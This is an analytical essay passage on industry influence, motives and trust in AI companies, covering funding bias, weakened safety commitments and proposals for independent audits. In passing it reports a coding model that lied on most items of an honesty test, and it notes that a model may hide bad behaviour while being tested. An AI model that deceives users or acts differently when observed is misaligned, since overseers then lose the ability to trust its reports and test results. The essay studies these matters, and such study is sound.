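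*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can influence science without fraud. They can leave unwelcome results unpublished, deny data to critics, and fund honest academics whose methods happen to suit them. In one example, Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' wellbeing with a lenient statistical test, which accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10 percent of the time. Academics working with Meta on the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrects for the number of outcomes examined. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, but the result was not significant under the stricter test.

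Either test is defensible, and the correction is good practice when researchers examine many outcomes. The difference is suspicious only because it made benefits easier to find than harms. However, Bak-Coleman and his co-authors chose their examples to support an argument, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

Some of the same researchers later counted industry ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature* and related journals (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). They found that 49 percent had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, though readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent of the papers. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The researchers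 admit that they can't prove the money caused this. If it did, readers would come away blaming users too much and platforms too little, even if every paper were correct.

AI companies usually publish their own models' test scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Only eight include any third-party evaluation, and 22 copy at least some rival models' scores from other reports, which may have tested them under different conditions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers publish the benchmarks on which their own models look strong. The developers of two Indian models gave no score for a widely used science test, and outsiders can't tell whether they skipped the test or withheld the result. If a developer usually publishes its good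 scores, a missing score is weak evidence that the model did badly.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every score by whether the developer, a third party or both produced it. Readers would then know whose errors to worry about, but they would still have to estimate how common those errors are. The label "third party" can also hide a developer's involvement. Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath, for instance, but OpenAI paid for it and had most of the answers.

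Research on AI coding assistants shows how hard it is to identify a funding effect from a few studies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of this research, calls GitHub's experiments on its own assistant, Copilot, rigorous, but relies where possible on independent work such as METR's. In GitHub's best-known experiment, programmers with Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. The difference could be a funding effect, but both results could also be right, because the programmers in GitHub's experiment were writing a small program from scratch, while those in METR's were working on large projects they already knew well. If GitHub's interest affected its result, it may have done so through the choice of task, which a check of the statistics would not reveal.

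The direction of the medical results probably carries over to AI better than their size does. In both fields, a company may test a product it wants to sell, choose what to compare it with, and decide which results to publish. But medicine has public trial registers and regulators who demand evidence before a sale, and AI mostly lacks these, so its funding effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because outsiders can often rerun a test on a public model within days, which nobody can do with a drug trial, and a company that expects this has less to gain from exaggerating. However, outsiders can't check unreleased models or incidents that only the company has records of, and these often provide the most important evidence about safety.

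Readers also have to work out what a company wants in each case. A company about to release a model wants a reassuring result. When raising money, the same company may want the model to seem formidable, and its safety team may want the model to seem dangerous when asking for more staff.

### Conviction and ideology

Many of the people who first warned about advanced AI had no financial reason to do so, but conviction can also distort judgement. In *Making Sense of Science*, the journalist Cornelia Dean describes men with prostate cancer who find that surgeons tend to recommend surgery and radiologists radiation. Each doctor may sincerely favour a treatment they have often seen work and know better than the other, though they also earn money from providing it.

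Sincerity offers little protection against bias. *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* points out that people are unaware of such biases, so a biased expert may feel objective and therefore be too confident. Expertise may not help much either. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are open to much the same biases as novices. For example, Yoshua Bengio has described how he avoided thinking about the dangers of his own research, though few people knew more about AI than he did.

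Psychotherapy research offers some evidence that conviction can measurably affect results. Researchers who compare two therapies tend to find that the one they believe in works better, a pattern known as the allegiance effect. The pattern may not all be bias, because people may deliver a therapy better when they believe in it, or believe in it because it works.

Now suppose the tester in the invented example is instead convinced that AI is dangerous, and says "unsafe" of 99 percent of unsafe systems but also of 50 percent of safe ones. After she warns us about a system, we should be only 66 percent confident that it is unsafe, but after she reassures us, we should be 98 percent confident that it is safe. If our only worry is that companies want to reassure us and campaigners want to alarm us, we should pay most attention when a company warns us or a campaigner reassures us.

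Financial interests and strong beliefs need different remedies, however, because a tester can sell her shares, as Beth Barnes did, but can't discard her opinions at will. A rule against testers with strong opinions about AI risk would exclude most people who have studied it, including those who think the risk is small. It also wouldn't be sensible to treat every belief as a conflict of interest, because the research might have led the person to the belief.

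Conviction can also do less damage when researchers disagree. A company's studies tend to err in the company's favour, while independent researchers with different beliefs make different mistakes and have reason to look for one another's. This protection is weaker in AI safety if the field is as close-knit as Ahmed and colleagues found, because ten researchers who learned their opinions from the same few people provide less evidence than ten who formed them separately. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against research from traditional academia, where it would be most likely to find disagreement. Other interviewees doubted the neutrality of research by companies.

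Conviction may distort research on AI as much as money does, though nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them. Conviction is also harder for outsiders to detect, because no public register lists people's hopes or fears.

### "Bootleggers and Baptists"

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why some regulations last. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep a law that also made the bootleggers money.

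The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are company executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and from models that anyone can download. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted and the Baptists to be disappointed. He also suggested that some of the Baptists were really bootleggers, since universities and campaign groups paid them to attack AI.

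If Andreessen's theory is meant to show that AI isn't dangerous, it commits the genetic fallacy. Sunday drinking did the same amount of harm no matter who profited from the ban. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a president who dismisses a senator's criticism as "politically motivated". The senator may well want votes, but the president hasn't answered the criticism.

Andreessen's theory is more useful for predicting what laws will look like, and readers can check those predictions against the text of a bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and the theory gave senators a good reason to ask who would be able to get a licence. It fits California's SB 53 less well, because the law's heaviest duties don't apply to smaller companies.

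The theory is also a reason to discount some testimony. An executive who would gain from licensing might call for it whether or not AI was dangerous, so legislators shouldn't treat his support as independent confirmation of what the Baptists say. But if he would support licensing in either case, his support isn't evidence against the danger either.

Andreessen's testimony also deserves less weight, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation might burden, but his opponents still have to answer his arguments. The opponents of regulation have their own bootleggers (investors who would save money) and Baptists (enthusiasts who think slowing technology is morally wrong). If such a coalition were enough to discredit a policy, it would discredit leaving AI alone as well as regulating it.

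## Does a motive bear on whether an organisation can be relied on?

Readers can test Andreessen's arguments now, but not what an AI company will do next year. Suppose a company's researchers see their new model behave strangely a week before its release, in a way that no law or safety policy covers. The managers could delay the release, investigate quietly or carry on, and outsiders might never hear about it. Outsiders would like to know in advance what sort of people will make that decision, and the founders' motives look like a good place to start.

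### What trust requires

Management researchers often begin with a 1995 model by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. In their model, people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

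Only benevolence is directly about motive. The managers in the example also need the ability to recognise that the strange behaviour is dangerous, and Anthropic's badly configured security tests showed that people worried about AI can lack that ability. They need integrity to apply their principles when doing so is inconvenient, but an ambitious person might do that out of pride. Their benevolence also has to extend to the right people, because managers who care deeply about their customers and staff might release the model for their sake, even though strangers would bear much of the risk.

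In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin based trust on interests instead. He argued that I trust you when I think your interests include mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Merely wanting the same thing isn't enough. For example, AI executives and the public both want to avoid extinction, but the executives might accept a higher risk of it because they would gain far more from success.

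Hardin's view gives a company's customers some reason for trust, since they can leave. But the company has no relationship to lose with most of the people a disaster would harm. And a company that believed it was about to build a superintelligence might stop needing customers, so the relationship would offer the least protection when the danger was greatest. Hardin also doubted that citizens could trust large institutions in his sense, because they know too little about the people inside.

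In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on his habits, whereas to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. Baier also thought that trusting means letting another person look after something we care about, with some discretion over how they do it.

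Even then, goodwill is not enough, because people who mean well can still go beyond what others trusted them to do. Baier imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it, though the parents had only trusted him to look after their child. Sam Altman's proposal in 2015 that five people should decide what was good for the world has the same fault, since nobody had given the five that authority, even if they all meant well.

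On Baier's account, motive matters a great deal to trust, but people can often manage with reliance alone. If fear of a lawsuit would make the managers delay the release, it hardly matters whether they also care about the public. But nobody has yet written a rule about the strange behaviour, so the managers may have no lawsuit to fear.

### The nonprofit form as reassurance

Founders can try to remove a bad motive instead of proving a good one. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in 1980 why people might prefer to deal with a nonprofit when they can't check what they are paying for. Someone who pays a relief charity to feed people overseas will probably never learn whether the food arrived. The owners of an ordinary company could send less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do so, because they aren't allowed to take the surplus as profit.

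It is even harder to check whether an AI laboratory is cautious than whether food was delivered. If a laboratory promises to test its models carefully, the public can't see the tests or the disasters they prevented. Hansmann's argument therefore gives outsiders a reason to prefer a nonprofit laboratory, even if they know nothing about its founders.

But the ban on distributing profits leaves staff free to seek high salaries and status, or to leave and found a company using what they have learned. Hansmann also noticed that officials did little to enforce the ban. A nonprofit struggles to raise capital because it can't sell shares, so the restriction that reassures donors also creates pressure to abandon the nonprofit form once the work becomes expensive. OpenAI cited the need for capital when it created a for-profit company. A donor who chose OpenAI in 2016 because it was a nonprofit was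 also relying, perhaps without realising it, on the founders' willingness to keep it one.

### Costly signals

Signals can help outsiders when the legal form doesn't settle the matter. A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would be too expensive for someone who lacked the quality it signals. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They described four ways in which a signal can be costly:

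- Tying hands: a company makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start and can't get the money back.
- Instalment costs: it commits itself to paying later and repeatedly, for example by accepting regular inspections.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover the cost over time, as when it invests in models that are easier to understand and later finds them easier to sell.

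*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report co-written by Helen Toner, describes Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as a costly signal of restraint and contrasts it with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, complained to her that the report had harmed the company. Her criticism was also a fairly costly signal, which makes it more convincing than the same criticism from a competitor.

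Giving up profit for safety can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a mission statement, as an invented example using Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company's founders are equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety, and that 95 percent of sincere founders and 90 percent of insincere ones publish a noble mission statement. Reading one should raise the observer's confidence in the founders' sincerity from 50 percent to only 51 percent. But if 60 percent of sincere founders and only 10 percent of insincere ones would at some point pause a profitable project for safety's sake, seeing such a pause should raise that confidence to 86 percent.

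If the founders had a clear opportunity to pause and didn't take it, an observer's confidence in their sincerity should fall to about 31 percent. It shouldn't fall further, because 40 percent of sincere founders wouldn't have paused either. If they did pause but gave up little by doing so, the pause is weaker evidence of sincerity. For example, if the product wasn't ready anyway, perhaps 40 percent of insincere founders would have announced a delay "for safety", and the observer should be only 60 percent confident that the founders are sincere.

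Confidence in the founders' sincerity is also different from confidence in what they will do. Suppose sincere managers would delay the release of the strangely behaving model 70 percent of the time, and otherwise might misjudge the danger, lose a vote or fear a rival. Insincere managers would delay 30 percent of the time, to avoid bad publicity. The costly pause was very good evidence about motive, raising the observer's confidence in the founders' sincerity by 36 points, from 50 to 86 percent. But it should raise the observer's expectation of a delay by only 14 points, from 50 to 64 percent. If a well-enforced law made both kinds of manager delay 90 percent of the time, their sincerity would make no difference to the prediction.

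### How people judge mixed motives

People don't calculate like this when they judge do-gooders. In one of the experiments they published in 2014 on what they called "tainted altruism", George Newman and Daylian Cain had people read about a man who volunteered at the workplace of a woman he hoped to attract. People thought worse of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than at a coffee shop, although only his work at the shelter helped homeless people.

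Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated two of the other experiments with 501 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They registered their hypothesis and methods in advance. Participants read about Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores. In one version he gives several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity will bring in customers. In another he spends the same amount on advertising, for the same reason. Some participants also read a reminder of what else he could have done with the money. They then rated how ethical he was, how much they approved of his behaviour and how much they liked him. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

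| What Mulberry did | Without a reminder | With a reminder of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to the hospital | 5.28 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising | 6.76 | 5.58 |

Without the reminder, people thought much worse of Mulberry for helping the hospital (a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for psychology). They also rated him as more deceptive (5.06 against 3.36). But when they read that he could have bought advertising, which would have given the hospital nothing, they preferred him as a donor.

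The second experiment suggests that this dislike could cost a charity money. The same participants imagined running either a charity or a corporation and made eleven choices between two fundraisers. One, Daniel P., kept a share of the proceeds, and his firm charged more but usually raised more. Participants running the charity gave up more money to avoid hiring him than those running the corporation did. They also rated him less moral (5.16 against 5.74), but rated the benefit of his work about the same. As in the original study, Alcala and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check or chose inconsistently, which removed 149 people. The difference in morality ratings remained when they included everyone.

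These experiments don't quite test mixed motives. Mulberry's only stated motive for the donation is publicity, and readers never learn whether he also cares about sick children. Founders of AI companies usually say they care about their cause, and many probably do, so people might judge them less harshly than Mulberry. But people might also judge them more harshly, because they have publicly claimed a better motive than his.

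*No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) reviews a large body of research on why generous people lose respect. Observers can't see motives, so they infer them from clues such as emotion, publicity and sacrifice. They judge a donation more by what the donor gave up than by how much good it did. They are also less impressed by donors who choose a charity for its cost-effectiveness than by those who give out of sympathy. Effective altruists may therefore look cold because they are trying to help as many people as possible.

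Some of the hostility comes from comparison. In experiments where people contribute to a common fund, members sometimes vote to expel the most generous person because he makes the rest look bad, whereas uninvolved onlookers rarely punish generosity. An executive whose own company takes fewer precautions is therefore a poor judge of whether a competitor's precautions are sincere. Raihani and Power also report that companies that emphasise the business case for good works tend to get better evaluations than those that emphasise the moral case, because they avoid looking hypocritical. An AI company might therefore be wise to admit that safety helps it win customers.

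### Whether marking down mixed motives is a mistake

The participants' first judgement was a mistake if the question is whether Mulberry did good. The hospital received millions of dollars and would have received nothing under the other plan. The participants seem to have recognised this after the reminder, since they reversed their judgement.

Some suspicion is reasonable when predicting what someone will do. A man who donates for publicity will probably stop when the publicity does, whereas a man who cares about the hospital may continue in secret. That is a reason to rank Mulberry the donor below a donor who cares, but not below Mulberry the advertiser, who was never going to give the hospital anything.

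How people judge Anthropic also depends on what they compare it with. Its defenders admire it because they compare it with a less careful company building the same models. Critics such as Bengio, who want researchers to leave the leading companies, compare its founders with people who refuse to build such models. Both sides could agree about the founders' motives and still reach opposite judgements. To settle the matter, they would have to agree on how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

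Two motives can make a founder more reliable. If careful testing both protects the public and attracts customers, a founder who stops caring about one reason still has the other. Mixed motives become a problem when they favour different actions, as they would if testing delayed a release long enough for the company to lose its lead. An observer then needs to know which motive is stronger, and can't learn that from a list of the founder's motives.

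### Praise for founders and reliance on organisations

Philosophers have argued about mixed and selfish motives for centuries, but mostly about whether people who act on them deserve praise. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought that the shopkeeper acted as duty requires, but that his action had no moral worth because he did not do it from duty.

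John Stuart Mill replied in effect, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Mill thought the motive had much to do with the worth of the rescuer but nothing to do with whether the rescue was right. In a footnote, he argued that a tyrant who rescues an enemy from the sea to torture him performs a different act, because pulling the man out is only the first step of what he intends. By the same reasoning, a founder who builds AGI to rule other people is doing something different from one who builds it to cure diseases, even if their first five years of work look identical.

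Kant and Mill disagree less than people often suppose, since both separate the act from the person. A follower of Kant can withhold praise from a founder who made his company careful because carefulness sells, and a follower of Mill can also think little of him while calling the company's careful acts right. A government cannot use either judgement to decide whether to let the company test its own models.

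The child in Kant's shop can rely on the shopkeeper as long as dishonesty would lose him business, whatever his acts are worth morally. Kant mentions that shopkeepers deal honestly where there is a lot of trade. If the shop were the only one for miles and customers couldn't read the prices, she would need an inspector or a shopkeeper who valued honesty for its own sake. Customers of AI companies can compare speed and price, but they can't see how carefully a company looked for dangers, so competition gives a selfish company much less reason to be careful than to be fast.

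### Have AI companies kept their promises?

A record of kept promises is probably the best evidence of reliability, and it can be compiled without knowing the founders' motives. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions about these commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

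A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scores therefore measure how open companies are about keeping their promises as much as whether they keep them. They also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. OpenAI came first a year after its board had dismissed its chief executive for a lack of candour, which is a reason not to treat such a score as a verdict on character.

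Many promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent. Vagueness also distorts comparisons between companies, because those that promise nothing definite cannot break a promise.

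Musk's company xAI, for example, made an unusually definite promise in August 2025 not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher draws on the work of The Midas Project, which campaigns against such conduct, but anyone can compare the two numbers. A company with a vaguer policy could have released the same model without breaking any promise.

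Companies can also change a promise before the time comes to keep it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety policies. He classified a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, when, or how strictly. Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. In 64 percent of material changes, the company's own account of the revision omitted which commitment had changed, how it had changed, or both. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figure is 30 percent.

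Seventy percent of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. Large organisations may lose track of their own changes, as NASA lost sight of accumulating risks before the Challenger disaster, but that would not obviously make weakenings go unannounced more often than strengthenings. Alternatively, companies may keep up a respectable appearance while changing what they do, which would explain the difference. Another possibility is that an employee summarising the new document can easily overlook a removed commitment, because its text no longer appears there.

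These figures call for some caution because one person designed the study and most of the coding was done by Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Zhu reran the coding to check the results, but no second person coded the changes independently. He also found that Anthropic had published a marked-up copy of every revision of its scaling policy since version 2.2, so readers could see what it deleted when it dropped its pledge to pause. This did not make anyone who had relied on the pledge safer, but Anthropic had not hidden the change.

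The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also found, in its safety index of July 2026, that AI companies were weakening their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+, and that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". Seven outside experts graded nine companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Four of the nine did not answer FLI's questionnaire, so their low grades may partly reflect the missing answers. FLI campaigns for slower development, and its co-founder Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first, so a company shouldn't be judged on these grades alone.

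Some founders of the companies in these studies feared extinction, and others have said little about it. The four companies that FLI accused of weakening their commitments include those whose founders worried earliest, so good motives evidently did not protect these commitments from competition.

### The case for checking instead of trusting

Outsiders would have much less need to know a company's motives if they could verify what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine AI companies in roughly the way accountants examine their finances. The auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would look at the whole company, because an audit limited to its best-known product could miss a more dangerous model that only its staff use.

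The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they spend months, review internal documents and interview staff in several departments. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but would often miss deliberate deception. At the third, auditors would stay for years, with full access to the models and the authority to investigate anything that worried them. At the fourth, they would check continuously for active attempts to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the two highest levels were not yet feasible, so for now auditors can do least about dishonest companies, whose motives should worry people most.

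Auditors have motives as well. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard collapsed after their auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients, and want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company. Some of the people behind the proposal might gain from it, because they work for organisations that would probably carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

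Companies have so far accepted the idea of external checks more readily than an obligation to undergo them. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the pledge that Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor and to make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so people who rely on it are still relying on the signatories' motives. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post in OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

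A binding law would help, but only if its penalties are large enough to deter companies and its standards are demanding. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law requires companies to follow their published safety policies, but lets them write those policies themselves. Gallagher complains that Anthropic met this requirement with a separate and much thinner document than its voluntary policy. An auditor checking Anthropic against that document would probably find that it had complied. Gallagher prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

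### What checking leaves out

People still have to apply a strict rule, and the rule can make it harder for them to judge honestly. Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's scaling policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities. If staff had found such an ability before the matching safeguards were ready, the policy could have required a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't think anyone gave in to the pressure. But the rule had moved the temptation from the decision to release a model to the measurement of its abilities, where outsiders are less likely to notice a biased judgement.

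A policy's wording also leaves room for judgement. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's own policy therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. Such a body would help with disagreements that outsiders know about, but someone inside the company must first decide to mention the problem.

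Testing also has limits. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. A model may also hide bad behaviour during a test, in which case passing is not reassuring. Even the best possible audit will leave some doubt, and the managers will have to decide how much of it to accept on other people's behalf.

So those who think character matters have a good argument. Rules and auditors deal with dangers that someone foresaw, but nobody foresaw the one facing the managers whose model is behaving strangely. They might be the only people who know about it, and whether they tell anyone will depend on their honesty, their courage and how much they care about the people at risk.

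But the founders' motives are not necessarily a good guide to what the managers will do. The founders may have left, and even sincere people behave differently under pressure. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 seminary students to walk to another building and give a short talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Sixty-three percent of those who thought they had time to spare offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who thought they were late. The students had also answered questions about why they were religious, and their answers did not predict who would stop. The sample was small, and being a few minutes late is not much like racing to build AGI, but the result is a reason to doubt that a founder's good intentions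 will still guide their decisions after years of time pressure.

Outsiders can also partly investigate the character of the people now making an organisation's decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read the records of release decisions and find out who had to approve them. If auditors learn that one department habitually cuts corners, they may find a danger that the technical tests missed, and they can better judge how far to believe the company's documents.

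How an organisation treats employees who raise concerns may be the most useful evidence of this kind, because colleagues who might report the next problem will notice. KSL reports that in October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair, but an OpenAI researcher who notices a model behaving strangely will probably think about them before deciding whom to tell.
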